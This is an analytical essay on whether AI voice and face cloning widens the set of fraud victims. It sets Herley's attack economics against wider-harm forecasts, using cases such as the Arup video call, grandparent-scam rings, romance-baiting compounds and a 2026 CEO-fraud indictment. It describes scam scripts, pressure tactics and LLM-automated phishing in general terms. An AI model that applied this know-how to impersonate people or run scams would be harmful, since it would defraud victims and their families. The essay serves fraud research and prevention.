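| 15 seconds | 33% | 30% |
| 3 seconds | 58% | 37% |
| 1 second | 74% | 39% |

In the middle column, cutting the requirement from half an hour to three seconds makes the number of people who can be copied about sixty times larger. That group then includes 58% of adults, so it can't even double after that. Laboratories reached three seconds in January 2023 and have stayed there, so if less data leads to more victims, most of that effect should be visible in records from the last three years. A further surge would need another cause, such as people posting more or software getting better at tracing relatives.

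Surveys of what people post suggest that the variant with a block of silent people is closer to the truth. A third of American adults used TikTok, and the most active quarter of those users made 98% of the group's public videos (Pew Research Center, 2024). About half of users had never posted a video, and 60% had never posted a public one; the typical poster had put up six (The Hill, *One-fourth of TikTok users responsible for nearly all content*). The remaining 40% of users amount to about 13% of American adults with a public TikTok video. By 2025, 37% of adults used TikTok (Gottfried and Park, 2025, *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*), which would raise the 13% to 15% if posting habits had stayed the same.

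This figure is closer to a lower bound than an estimate, because it covers one platform and leaves out clips that friends, schools and employers post. On the other hand, plenty of TikTok videos contain no speech by the person who posted them. European figures are broader but cruder. The Lisbon Council's *People who participated in social networks (2025)*, which uses Eurostat data, reports that 67% of the population participated in 2025, counting anyone who creates a profile, posts a message or shares content. The Brussels Times' *Vast majority of EU internet users protected their data in 2025* reports that 46% of EU internet users limit access to their profiles or shared storage. In Ireland it is half, according to the CSO, the national statistics office. Very roughly, that leaves a quarter to a third of Europeans with an open profile, and many of those profiles contain photographs and text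 but no speech.

If a large share of adults really have nothing online, the widening ended even earlier. In the last column, offenders who need 15 seconds can already copy three quarters of the people they could ever copy, and lowering the requirement to three seconds adds only seven percentage points.

Offenders can get around this ceiling, which is probably the best argument that a three-second sample still matters. Anyone who has a person's phone number can call and record their voicemail greeting, or the few words they say before hanging up on a silent caller. This doesn't work for collecting voices in bulk, because the offender needs each person's number and must make a separate call for each voice. But staying off social media protects a person less than the surveys imply, and faces are even easier to collect than voices.

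### Calls to relatives

Harm is forecast to reach ordinary people by two routes, of which calls to relatives are the better known. Offenders impersonate young people, who are the easiest to find, and deceive their relatives. According to Eurostat, 89% of people aged 16 to 29 use social networks, compared with 67% of all people.

A grandparent who posts nothing can still be reached this way if an offender can copy one relative. If a share $p$ of people are copyable and somebody has $n$ relatives for whom they would pay, the chance that an offender could copy at least one of them is $1-(1-p)^n$. With five such relatives, the chance is 5% at the half-hour era's 0.9%, 50% at the 13% from TikTok alone, and 99% at the 58% from the middle column. Relatives tend to have similar habits, so the real chances are lower. Even so, the number of people a clone *could* deceive grows faster than the number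 offenders could copy, and it gets close to everyone sooner.

It is harder to establish whether offenders have taken advantage of this. The most famous case involves Jennifer DeStefano, a mother of four from Scottsdale, Arizona, who described it in a written statement to the US Senate (2023). Gizmodo dates the call to 20 January 2023. Her 15-year-old daughter Briana was away training for ski races when DeStefano answered an unknown number and heard what she took to be Briana, sobbing that she had messed up. A man then threatened to drug Briana and leave her in Mexico. He asked for $1 million, then settled for $50,000 in cash. When DeStefano asked for bank details, he refused and said his men would pick DeStefano up in a white van with a bag over her head.

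DeStefano was outside a dance studio, and other mothers there acted as what criminologists call guardians. One called emergency services while another helped DeStefano's younger daughter call the family. DeStefano's husband found Briana safe in bed. Nobody paid anything, and the police treated the incident as a prank call.

The witness list for the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) describes DeStefano as a "Victim of AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam". The evidence that anyone used AI is weaker than this label suggests. The emergency operator said that such a scam existed, and DeStefano was certain that the voice and the sobs were those of her daughter Briana. Her statement mentions no recording of the call, no analysis and no suspect. A scammer could at least have found Briana's voice, since The Daily Wire's *Mom Tells Senate Terrifying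 Story Of Ransom Plot Using AI* reported that she had no public social media accounts but had given interviews for school and sports.

The stories that neighbours brought to DeStefano afterwards weaken the case that the callers used cloning. Some had heard the voices of young children who had no phones and weren't on social media, so it is hard to see where an offender would have got recordings of them. More likely, frightened parents mistook strangers' voices for their children's, as many Japanese parents had done before cloning software existed. One call failed because of the caller's wording, which voice cloning doesn't supply. DeStefano's mother, who is hard of hearing, kept asking a caller with her son's voice to repeat himself until she noticed that her son wouldn't use those words, and she told him to call his real mother.

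Gary Schildhorn, the Philadelphia lawyer whose remark about his son's "exact cadence" AARP quoted, gave his full account in *Modern Scams* (2023), testimony to the Senate's Special Committee on Aging. His case is often listed among those of the cloning era, but the call came in February 2020. A voice like his son's said he had crashed into a pregnant woman's car, was under arrest and might have a broken nose. Callers posing as a public defender and a court followed, each using a different number. They ended up demanding $9,000, payable at what turned out to be a bitcoin kiosk. While driving to the bank, Schildhorn called his daughter-in-law, and his son soon appeared on a video call, unhurt.

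Schildhorn says that cloning is the only conclusion he can come up with. But the broken nose is the same excuse callers used in the FTC's 2018 complaints to explain a voice that sounded wrong, and somebody with a perfect copy wouldn't need it. When Schildhorn promised to ring straight back, the "son" also answered that the police had taken his phone. Software in 2020 might have managed that with a prepared line, but a human actor could have done it without one. The accomplices were skilled in other ways too, promptly sending Schildhorn a fake listing when he couldn't find the lawyer in a professional directory.

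Later cases have the same gap. The mother in Malwarebytes' account of the $15,000 bail call also went by what she heard. None of these accounts includes a recording, a seized computer or a confession, any of which would settle whether the voice was cloned.

Pictures leave better evidence because they stay on the phone, where an investigator can compare them with the original. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) describes criminals who take photographs from social media, alter them, and text them to relatives as proof that they are holding somebody. INTERPOL also reports fake kidnappings that use generated images and videos. These reports are the clearest sign so far that offenders copy private people to deceive their families, and one photograph is enough data to do it. They don't show how common the practice is. According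 to *AI Voice Cloning*, an online guide to these scams, people reported losing only a little over $5 million to distress calls in which they suspected AI, out of $893 million in AI-linked losses reported to the FBI for 2025.

### Identity checks and blackmail

The other route targets a bank's identity checks instead of a relative. Many banks let new customers open an account by photographing an identity document and then filming their own face, and some recognise existing customers by voice on the phone. An offender can present a copied face or voice to these checks, where either software or an employee who has never met the customer decides whether to accept it. The copied person can end up with an empty account or a loan they never took out. In a call to a grandparent, by contrast, the grandparent bears the loss and the copied student loses nothing.

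An identity document carries a photograph of its owner, so whoever steals it also gets the sample needed to clone the owner's face. Hong Kong police have described a gang that used eight lost identity cards to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts, and that fooled facial recognition with generated likenesses at least 20 times. The scheme did not require the cardholders to have ever been online. The best-known case of a cloned voice passing an identity check is a demonstration from 2023, when the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own account at Lloyds, a British bank, by playing a clone of his voice to its telephone system.

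Kurshan and colleagues, who include researchers at BlackRock and Capital One, say that criminals use deepfakes to get past call centres and drain customers' accounts, and that financial firms are still adopting voice checks. INTERPOL has found sellers of "synthetic identity kits" with video avatars, cloned voices and biometric data. It is particularly worried about children, because criminals can build identities from the photographs and personal details that parents post of them, and the theft often stays hidden until the child grows up. Children have no savings and nobody would have thought them worth impersonating to a bank, so they are the sort of new victim that Brundage and colleagues' argument implies.

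But criminals have other ways past a bank's checks. In INTERPOL's most detailed case, from South America, a gang took over customers' phone numbers to intercept security codes and forged their fingerprints with laser equipment, without using a cloned face or voice. Europol expects criminals to keep looking for technical ways around biometric checks, and it sees pressure on online banks that sign up customers quickly, but it still regards manipulation and human error as the greatest weaknesses.

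*How identity fraud is changing in the age of AI*, by Cloud, Brovin and Severyukhin, calls identity fraud a "broadly distributed societal issue" that is no longer confined to vulnerable people. All three are executives at Sumsub, which sells identity verification. Companies that run these checks have the best view of them, but also a reason to sound the alarm. In Sumsub's data, the overall fraud rate fell from 2.6% to 2.2% between 2024 and 2025, while multi-step attacks rose by 180%. AI-assisted forgeries rose from none to 2% of the fake documents Sumsub caught, a count that would exclude forgeries good enough to pass. Fewer and more elaborate attacks would be surprising if attackers had stopped choosing their targets carefully, though the crude attacks may have moved to places with no checks.

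Blackmail with fabricated images also harms the copied person directly. An offender uses ordinary photographs of someone to generate an explicit picture, then threatens to send it to the person's family and employer. Victims who pay know that the picture is fake but fear that other people won't. INTERPOL says that anyone with accessible images online is a potential victim, and its member countries in every region report such cases. Of the harms in this forecast, this one probably follows most directly from a lower data requirement, because the offender doesn't have to find a relative, imitate a manner of speaking or get past a bank.

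### Predictions for age, income and family ties

If harm is spreading in this way, the victims' ages should reflect it. In calls to relatives, the people whose voices are copied should be mostly teenagers and young adults, and the people deceived should include more parents in their forties and fifties as well as grandparents. DeStefano, the parent of a 15-year-old, fits this pattern. Fraud against identity checks should affect adults of every age who have an account or a document to lose, and some children.

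The forecast implies that targeting will depend less on income. As each attempt gets cheaper, people with less money become worth calling, so the number of victims should rise faster than the total lost, and the typical loss should fall. If instead losses per victim rise while the number of victims stays level, attackers are using cheap labour to target people more precisely, which Brundage and colleagues also predicted.

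The prediction about family ties is the most distinctive, because a caller with a clone has to start from a particular voice, whereas callers in the older scam did not. A pensioner whose six grandchildren post on TikTok should therefore get more of these calls than a richer neighbour without children or a pensioner whose six grandchildren post nothing. For identity checks, the risk should depend on whether somebody's documents or personal data have leaked, and relatives should make no difference. A survey could test the prediction about calls by asking people who received one whether the relative being impersonated had any speech online, and comparing them with people of the same age who received none.

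## The view that copies go where the money is

People who reason from the offender's profits expect firms, officials and wealthy older people to remain the main targets, no matter how many voices can be copied. A pensioner whose grandchildren post on TikTok may be easy to reach, but an offender also has to make money from the call.

### Why most people escape most attacks

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why only a small fraction of internet users seemed to fall victim to attacks each year, when close to two billion people were online and many neglected basic security. Under the usual model of security, an attacker would try everything and get in through the weakest point. Herley argued that most attacks on most people would lose money, so nobody carries them out.

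Herley sorted attacks by how their costs grow. A scalable attack costs about the same however many people it reaches. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, an account of Herley's talk, explained that sending ten million phishing emails costs barely more than sending five million. A targeted attack takes work for each person, so reaching twice as many people costs about twice as much. In Herley's comparison, the budget that sends 350 million spam emails pays for approaching only 386 people by hand.

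A targeted attacker reaches fewer people, so they have to get more from each one. Suppose, using invented figures, that one spam email in ten million finds a buyer and one personal approach in a hundred succeeds. The spammer then gets 35 victims and the targeted attacker about four, so the targeted attacker must take about nine times as much from each victim to earn the same. Herley concluded that targeting works only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can see who they are.

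Wealth is concentrated enough that a targeted attacker does better to ignore most people. Herley estimated that under 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. The Federal Reserve's household surveys suggest a share several times larger, but still a minority. Identifying the rich is difficult, as Herley admitted, but companies are easier to judge because many publish their accounts.

Herley and his colleague Dinei Florêncio gave an example in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that also applies to calls to families. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. An offender who wants to match a million voices to the phone numbers of the speakers' grandparents has the same problem, unless software can do the matching cheaply.

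### When an attempt pays

*Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, a later paper in the same line of work, starts from the rule that attackers must make a profit in expectation, meaning on average over all their attempts. An attempt pays when

$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that it succeeds, $L$ is what the target loses if it does, and $c$ is the cost of making the attempt, which the offender pays either way. The table applies the rule to an invented firm and an invented family.

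| Target | Loss if it works | Chance of success | Expected take | Net gain at $500 an attempt | Net gain at $5 an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | $500,000 | 1% | $5,000 | $4,500 | $4,995 |
| Family | $5,000 | 2% | $100 | −$400 | $95 |

Calling the family would lose money on average at $500 an attempt. At $5 it would be profitable, but an attempt on the firm would still yield about fifty times as much. Cheaper copying therefore adds families to the list of targets without removing firms.

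Most victims can therefore be less wealthy targets even while wealthier ones lose most of the money. If offenders make 1,000 attempts on firms and 10,000 on families, they deceive 10 firms and 200 families. Families are 95% of the victims, but they lose $1 million and the firms lose $5 million. This depends on the mix of attempts, because with fifty attempts on families for every one on a firm, the two groups would lose the same amount, and above that ratio families would lose more.

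Offenders with limited time have a good reason to stay below fifty, because targeting families leaves them less time for firms. Collecting the money also takes labour that voice cloning doesn't reduce, since 200 households mean 200 cash pick-ups or transfers to launder. But software that runs whole conversations would loosen the limit on time. Competition also pushes offenders towards families. Herley has pointed out that independent attackers go after the same victims and lower one another's returns. A finance department that gets a fake email from its chief executive every week will become harder to fool.

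The example overstates the effect of cheap cloning because copying is only part of the cost of an attempt. If $400 of the original $500 pays for finding out who loves whom and for a caller's time, an attempt still costs $400 even if copying is free, which is four times what the family is worth to the scammer. Families become worth calling only when the whole attempt costs less than $100.

By the same arithmetic, wealthy older people belong on the list with firms. The FTC's median loss to scammers posing as relatives is $9,000 for the older group and about $2,000 for all ages. At a 2% success rate, that makes a call worth $180 for the older group and about $40 for all ages. If an attempt costs between $40 and $180, only calls to the older group are profitable.

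Herley's reasoning conflicts less with that of Brundage and colleagues than their conclusions suggest. If software did all the work that a targeted attack now requires for each person, the attack would become scalable, and under Herley's own model it would reach everyone. The two forecasts differ on how much of that work will remain.

### Cloned executives, 2019 to 2026

The best evidence for Herley's side is fraud against companies. The earliest well-known case was in March 2019, when the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from somebody who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the caller told him to pay a Hungarian supplier €220,000 ($243,000) within the hour, and he did. The security company Sophos reported that he had recognised a slight German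 accent and the "melody" of his boss's speech. *Scammers Use AI-Generated Voice Deepfake to Steal Almost $250,000 from CEO* (Hudson, 2019) describes three calls. In the second, the caller claimed to have reimbursed the money, and in the third, the caller asked for another payment, which the executive did not make. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, is the source for the use of AI, but it did not name the companies or identify the recordings that the callers had copied.

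The next case involved far more money. On 15 January 2020, the Hong Kong branch manager of a Japanese company took a call from a voice he believed was the company's director. The caller said that the company was about to buy another one and that a lawyer would coordinate the purchase. After receiving emails from the "director" and the "lawyer", including a letter of authorisation, the manager transferred $35 million. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* quotes the court filing in which investigators in the United Arab Emirates sought American help. Many retellings wrongly place the manager at a bank in the Emirates, but only the investigators were Emirati. They blamed "deep voice" technology and at least 17 people, and traced two payments totalling about $416,000 to a bank in the United States. They did not specify which recordings of the director the gang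 had used.

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, got an email about confidential transactions, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain. He had doubts but put them aside after a video conference with people who appeared to be the finance chief and other colleagues, Fortune (2024) reported, and he then sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that everyone else on the call was fake and that the offenders had made the copies from YouTube videos.

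The technique was less advanced than the headlines implied. According to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to a legislator in June 2024, the offenders had recorded the whole conference in advance, so the employee never had a conversation with a copy. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the payment instructions by instant message. In May 2024 a multinational trading company lost nearly HK$4 million (about $510,000) in much the same way. A WhatsApp message from a fake finance chief led to a half-hour video meeting, in which the offenders played altered versions of public videos.

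A caller who answers questions runs a greater risk of being exposed than one who plays a recording. A 2024 impersonation attempt at Ferrari, mentioned in ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*, failed when an executive asked the caller posing as the chief executive about a book the real chief executive had recently recommended.

The largest single loss came to light in September 2026 at Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo. Its chairman believed a fraudulent request and told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers to foreign accounts, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026). *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that he thought he was talking to a lawyer. TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message* puts the loss at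 €95 million and says the chairman lost his post. These details come from unnamed sources. As in 2019, the scam deceived someone at the top of the firm, where one person can order large transfers.

### The $129 million indictment

In November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, announced in the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the Trump administration's term for AI. Prosecutors allege that the men and their accomplices took about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. Police arrested them in Spain and Britain, and the US extradition requests are pending. No court has convicted any of the men on these charges, and Sheetrit's lawyers deny them, as *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) reports.

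The alleged method resembles the 2020 case. Accounting staff got an email in the chief executive's name, asking for help with a confidential deal. Software then imitated the executive's voice, and sometimes face, on a phone or video call. The "executive" referred the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, who gave the bank details. Prosecutors say Soall usually played the lawyer, using a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call" (ABC News, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*, 2026). The lawyer's voice didn't need to be cloned, because the employee had never heard it.

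The lawyer also discouraged employees from checking with colleagues. If one asked whether anybody else had signed the non-disclosure agreement, the scripted answer was that the boss had expected the question and nobody else had signed yet. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* takes this detail from the indictment, along with a failed attempt in October 2024 on a New York investment bank, where an employee authorised a payment of about $2.85 million but the back office stopped it.

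*CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) lists six of the alleged losses: $11.5 million at a British technology company, $5.2 million at a Florida pet food company, nearly $5 million at a Missouri hospital, $4.6 million at a Massachusetts finance company, $2.9 million at a California hospital and $2.6 million at a Rhode Island bank.

These figures allow a rough check on the invented firm in the table. Prosecutors say the men targeted thousands of companies. If that means between 2,000 and 10,000, the gang took an average of $13,000 to $65,000 per company approached, including those that paid nothing. The six losses average about $5.3 million. At that average, $129 million would come from about 24 victims, a success rate of roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. The true number of victims is probably higher, since reporters tend to name the biggest losses, but that wouldn't change the average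 taken per company approached. The invented success rate of 1% is therefore at the high end, and the invented loss of $500,000 is far too low. By comparison, a pensioner with $9,000 to lose would bring in an average of only $180 per call at a 2% success rate. If the allegations are accurate, an offender who could run this scheme would have had little financial reason to call grandparents instead.

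### Officials

Senior officials are worth copying for reasons other than their money. The FBI warned in May 2025 that impersonators had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials since April. Many of the recipients were current or former officials or their contacts. The impersonators built rapport, then tried to get into the recipients' personal accounts, for example by sending a malicious link presented as a way to move the conversation to another messaging service.

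The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (December 2025) traces the activity back to at least 2023. The impostors posed as White House and Cabinet officials and members of Congress, and contacted officials' relatives and acquaintances. They chatted about a subject the recipient knew well, proposed a meeting with the president or offered a seat on a company's board. Some then asked for a copy of a passport, a money transfer to an overseas bank or an introduction to someone else.

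They also asked for a code that would let them copy the recipient's contact list. Such a list shows who knows whom and gives the numbers to call, which someone cloning a student's voice has to find separately. An official's account can therefore make the next impersonation easier, which makes the official a more valuable target. The FBI didn't publish the number of victims or the sums lost, so the campaign is evidence of whom offenders choose but not of how often they succeed.

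### How much the data requirement matters for firms

Almost all the people copied in these cases could have been copied before one-shot cloning. Chief executives speak on earnings calls, at conferences and in promotional videos, and the method that Arık and colleagues tested in 2018 needed at most five minutes of speech. The impersonation calls of 2019 and 2020 came years before VALL-E cut the sample to three seconds. Politicians have left even more recordings. A lower data requirement matters least for executives and politicians, though better and cheaper software has probably made each attempt easier.

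Lower-ranking people, such as a regional manager or the owner of a ten-person business, may have only a few seconds of speech online, so cloning from short samples makes it possible to copy them for the first time. The expected-return rule also favours small firms over families. An attempt with a 1% chance of taking $50,000 from a firm has an expected return of $500, five times that of the family in the table, so as costs fall, small firms should become targets well before households.

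A middle manager's voice, however, is worth less than the chief executive's because it carries less authority over payments. It has narrower uses, such as asking a colleague for a password or telling a customer that the firm's bank details have changed. An ordinary employee's face was useful in one alleged fraud. According to the US Department of Justice, managers at a telecommunications company hid the employee's departure in 2020 and collected his salary until May 2025. When human resources staff in Malaysia asked for a video call with him, the managers allegedly used an AI program to put his face on a stand-in. But the alleged offenders worked at his company and already knew whom they needed to imitate, so the case is a poor guide to what strangers will do.

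There is better evidence that smaller firms are being deceived. The victims in the New York indictment include a pet food company and regional hospitals, and the employees who took the calls were often junior, but the copied person was still usually the chief executive. Cheaper attempts seem to have led offenders to target smaller companies, but not to copy people much less senior within them.

Survey figures suggest a much broader problem, but they are probably inflated. According to the law firm Steptoe, a late 2024 survey by the finance software company Medius found that scammers using deepfakes had targeted over half of businesses in the US and UK, and that 43% had fallen victim. It is hard to believe that 43% had lost money to a deepfake by then. Medius sells software to finance departments, and managers who answer such surveys may count any suspicious call.

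Hong Kong police count actual reports, and their figures at first followed the pattern Herley's argument predicts. In the first five months of 2024, online scams rose by less than 1%, from 12,984 to 13,097, while losses rose by 37% to HK$2.2 billion. A police insider told Lo (2024) that two deepfake scams partly explained the increase in losses. If these were the Arup and trading company cases, they account for about a third of the increase. Kong (2025), in *Hong Kong records HK$3.6 billion in cybercrime losses*, reports that losses from technology crime rose a further 18% in the first seven months of 2025, despite fewer cases. Police said criminals had become better at using AI to pick out high-value targets.

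The largest of the three deepfake fraud cases that the Hong Kong government counted from January to November 2024 targeted individuals, though, not a company. A syndicate used deepfakes in online dating to draw people into cryptocurrency investments. The case involved more than HK$360 million, compared with HK$200 million for Arup. Many smaller losses can add up to more than one large one, as in the example with fifty calls to families for every firm.

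The pattern did not continue into 2026. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026) reports that police recorded no deepfake-related scams from January to May. They also recorded 13.9% fewer technology crimes than a year earlier, with 17.1% lower losses. Police can count only the fakes that somebody recognises, and a good voice clone on an ordinary phone call may leave no trace. Still, a fake executive who takes millions usually prompts an investigation, so a wave of cases on the scale of Arup's would have been hard to miss.

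## The view that cloning changes little about who is defrauded

Hong Kong's five months without a recorded deepfake scam would not surprise people who hold the third view. They accept that almost anyone's voice can now be copied, and many of them expect AI to increase fraud. But they think fraudsters have been limited by their supply of phone numbers of people likely to pay, irreversible ways to collect money, and workers to do the talking, rather than by the difficulty of copying a voice. If they are right, the victims will still be largely the people whom fraudsters can reach with their lists, payment channels and workers.

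### A grandparent ring without clones

In March 2025, US prosecutors in Vermont unsealed charges against 25 Canadians over a grandparent scam. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's *25 Canadian nationals connected to nationwide multi-million dollar "grandparent scam"* (2025) puts the alleged losses at more than $21 million, taken from elderly people in more than 40 states between summer 2021 and June 2024. The callers worked in call centres around Montréal and usually claimed to be a grandchild who had been arrested after a car crash and needed bail, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *25 Canadians charged in multimillion-dollar American 'grandparent scam'*. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days reported that accomplices posing as bail bondsmen collected the money at the victims' homes. When Canadian police searched several of the call centres, they found many of the defendants on the phone to elderly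 people in Virginia, according to Global News.

Prosecutors described a scheme that used telephones, a script and couriers, and did not mention cloned voices. Prosecutors can leave out a tool they don't need to prove fraud, but the Vermont prosecutors would probably have mentioned cloning if they had found it, since their colleagues in New York put AI in the title of the announcement when they charged three men with CEO fraud in November 2026. The ring kept operating for more than a year after VALL-E showed that three seconds of speech were enough to clone a voice.

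The ring needed a lot of labour. Prosecutors had already charged nine others, and the IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged in connection with nationwide multimillion-dollar “grandparent scam”* (2026) reports charges against seven more, for a total of 41. If each household lost $9,000, the FTC's median for people aged 70 and over who sent cash, the ring had about 2,300 victims, or two a day for nearly three years. Someone had to pick up the cash from each victim, and a better voice on the phone doesn't speed that up. According to the U.S. Secret Service (2025), an earlier ring, active from August 2020 to May 2021, also divided the work among callers, couriers and money launderers, and took over $3 million from hundreds of people.

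Several features of the script make up for an imperfect voice. Panic changes what the listener expects to hear, since few grandparents know how a grown grandson sounds when he is sobbing in a police station, and it makes asking him questions seem cruel. The listener can also blame a bad line for the mismatch. The second caller, a lawyer or bondsman, matters most because the victim has never heard the real person's voice, so the scammer doesn't need to copy one. The same is true of the fake lawyer in CEO fraud. The "grandson" has to be convincing for only a sentence or two before the second caller takes over and explains how much to pay, whom to expect at the door and why to keep quiet.

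How much cloning could add depends on how many people already accept an actor's voice. If 80% of those who stay on the line do, a perfect clone can increase the number of victims by at most a quarter. If only 10% do, the number could rise tenfold. People who hold the third view expect the share to be closer to 80%.

### Lovers the victim has never met

A fraudster who invents a person doesn't need a likeness. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme FRONTLINE, describes Simon, a widower who looked for company online after his wife died. He met "Emily", who took $800,000 from him within months. The reporters used leaked documents and cryptocurrency addresses to trace Emily to a compound in Myanmar, and showed Simon her fake profile and hundreds of pages of their conversations.

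For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 about how such compounds work. They spoke to 115 low-level scammers, most of whom traffickers had forced into the work, and 30 managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The compounds run what the researchers call romance-baiting. Workers start an online friendship or romance, often with a text that seems to have reached the wrong number, and after weeks or months steer the target to a fake investment website. The site shows invented profits until the target runs out of money. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

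In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and chatted with them, and the rest extracted the money, laundered it or ran the technology. In the first few conversations, workers had to learn the target's age, job, family background, hobbies and investment experience. The team then dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. One survivor had posed as a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, a line of work that most men wouldn't ask much about.

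These operations therefore pick people who have savings and are lonely and trusting. Whether a target's grandchildren post videos has no bearing on it.

In 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, every insider said that workers in the compounds used ChatGPT daily to polish messages, draft replies and translate. At least three quarters also described faked faces and voices, which workers mostly used for short video calls that "proved" the persona was real. Scammers with stolen photographs used to have to refuse such calls, so face-swapping has removed one of the few checks available to a target. The swapped face only has to match the pictures that the target has already seen. Cloning a face from one photograph lets scammers copy almost any attractive stranger, but they still look for targets with money.

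Translation probably has more effect than face-swapping on who is deceived. Insiders said that ChatGPT let them work in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian at the level of a native speaker. On the third view, this should bring in new victims because it removes a limit on labour.

The Hong Kong deepfake dating ring that police broke up in 2024 worked in much the same way and didn't need recordings of anyone its targets knew.

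In other romance scams, the victim knows of the person being impersonated but has never met them. Rolling Stone UK recounts that Anne, a 53-year-old French interior designer, heard from someone claiming to be Brad Pitt's mother, who said her son needed someone like Anne. Messages from "Pitt" followed. According to Belgian Police's *The "Love Scammers" have already caused millions of euros to be lost*, the scammer played Pitt, his mother and his doctor in turn, and took €830,000 between February 2023 and June 2024. Anne believed she was paying for medical treatment, and that Pitt couldn't reach his own money because of his divorce. The scammers sent her selfies made with AI, according to PhilSTAR Life's *Woman loses $850,000 to scammers posing as Brad Pitt* (2025).

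Pitt has appeared in films for decades, so scammers could have copied him even with the methods of 2017, which needed more data. Anne had never spoken to him, so she couldn't judge whether the messages sounded like him. She did have doubts, and told French television that "at first I said to myself that it was fake". Like the bondsman in a grandparent scam, the mother and the doctor were strangers who vouched for the story. Belgian police describe two similar cases. A Quebec man sold his house and lost about €245,000 to someone posing as the singer Lara Fabian, and a Belgian woman in her seventies lost several thousand euros to someone posing as the singer Pierre Garnier.

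*Viral scam* (Mouriquand, 2026) describes how strangers harassed Anne online after she told her story. Such ridicule discourages other victims from coming forward, so complaint counts probably understate how common romance scams are.

### Why an absurd story can pay

Victims also partly select themselves. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why people who email strangers about a hidden fortune still say they are in Nigeria, a country many recipients associate with this fraud. Of the emails collected on one website, 51% named Nigeria and 34% named another West African country.

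The explanation lies in the scammer's time. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but everyone who replies takes up hours of correspondence, and many back out before paying. Herley calls a target viable if an attack on them ends in a profit. Let $d$ be the share of targets who are viable, $G$ the net gain from each of them, and $C$ the cost wasted on each of the others. Attacking everyone pays if $dG$ is more than $(1-d)C$, which rearranges to

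$$d > \frac{C}{G+C}$$

If one person in a hundred is viable, a success has to bring in 99 times what a failure costs for the scammer to break even. For the Nigerian story, Herley suggested that perhaps one person in 10,000 is viable, or fewer. A scammer who corresponded with everyone mildly curious would lose money. The absurd story screens out people who would search the web or ask a relative, and those who still reply are the best prospects. Herley argued that a more believable email would attract more people who eventually pay, but would earn the scammer less.

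Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that each payer loses $2,000.

| Email | Replies | People who pay | Profit at $20 a conversation | Profit at $0.20 a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 10,000 | 50 | −$100,000 | $98,000 |
| Absurd | 500 | 30 | $50,000 | $59,900 |

If each conversation costs the scammer $20, sending the believable email brings in 20 more victims but loses a lot of money. So the somewhat sceptical people who would have fallen for it never receive it.

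Herley also warned that rich people are easy to identify but not necessarily viable targets, because an attacker has to be able to get their money out. Having paid a scammer before is a better sign. He suggested that people who have fallen for a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for an offer to recover the money. Another scammer did approach Simon, offering to put him in touch with the Secret Service for a further payment.

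The opening of an old grandparent call is also a filter. People who answer a sobbing stranger with "Steve, is that you?" show that they may be fooled, and the caller loses only a few seconds on everyone else. A good clone would weaken this filter, because it would also hold the attention of people who will ring the real grandson before paying. DeStefano and Schildhorn both believed the voice, but they checked and paid nothing. If the voices were clones, the callers got long conversations but no money from using them.

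### What cheap conversation changes

The last column of the table is a problem for this argument. At 20 cents a conversation, the believable email earns more than the absurd one, so scammers have no reason to put sceptics off. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) made this point against Herley in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. They argued that the work of persuading people after the first reply limits scams, and that chatbots would let one person with a laptop run hundreds or thousands at once. They also said that many more people might fall for a subtle and patient scammer than would believe a message from the king of Nigeria.

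Experiments suggest that software can do much of this work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tested personalised phishing emails on 101 people in four groups. Emails by human experts and fully automated emails each got 54% of recipients to click a link, compared with 12% for generic emails. The software's research on each target was accurate in 88% of cases. With about 25 people per group, the equal result for humans and software is imprecise, but the gap between both and the generic emails is too big to be luck. The study measured clicks, and clicking a link is a much smaller step than sending money.

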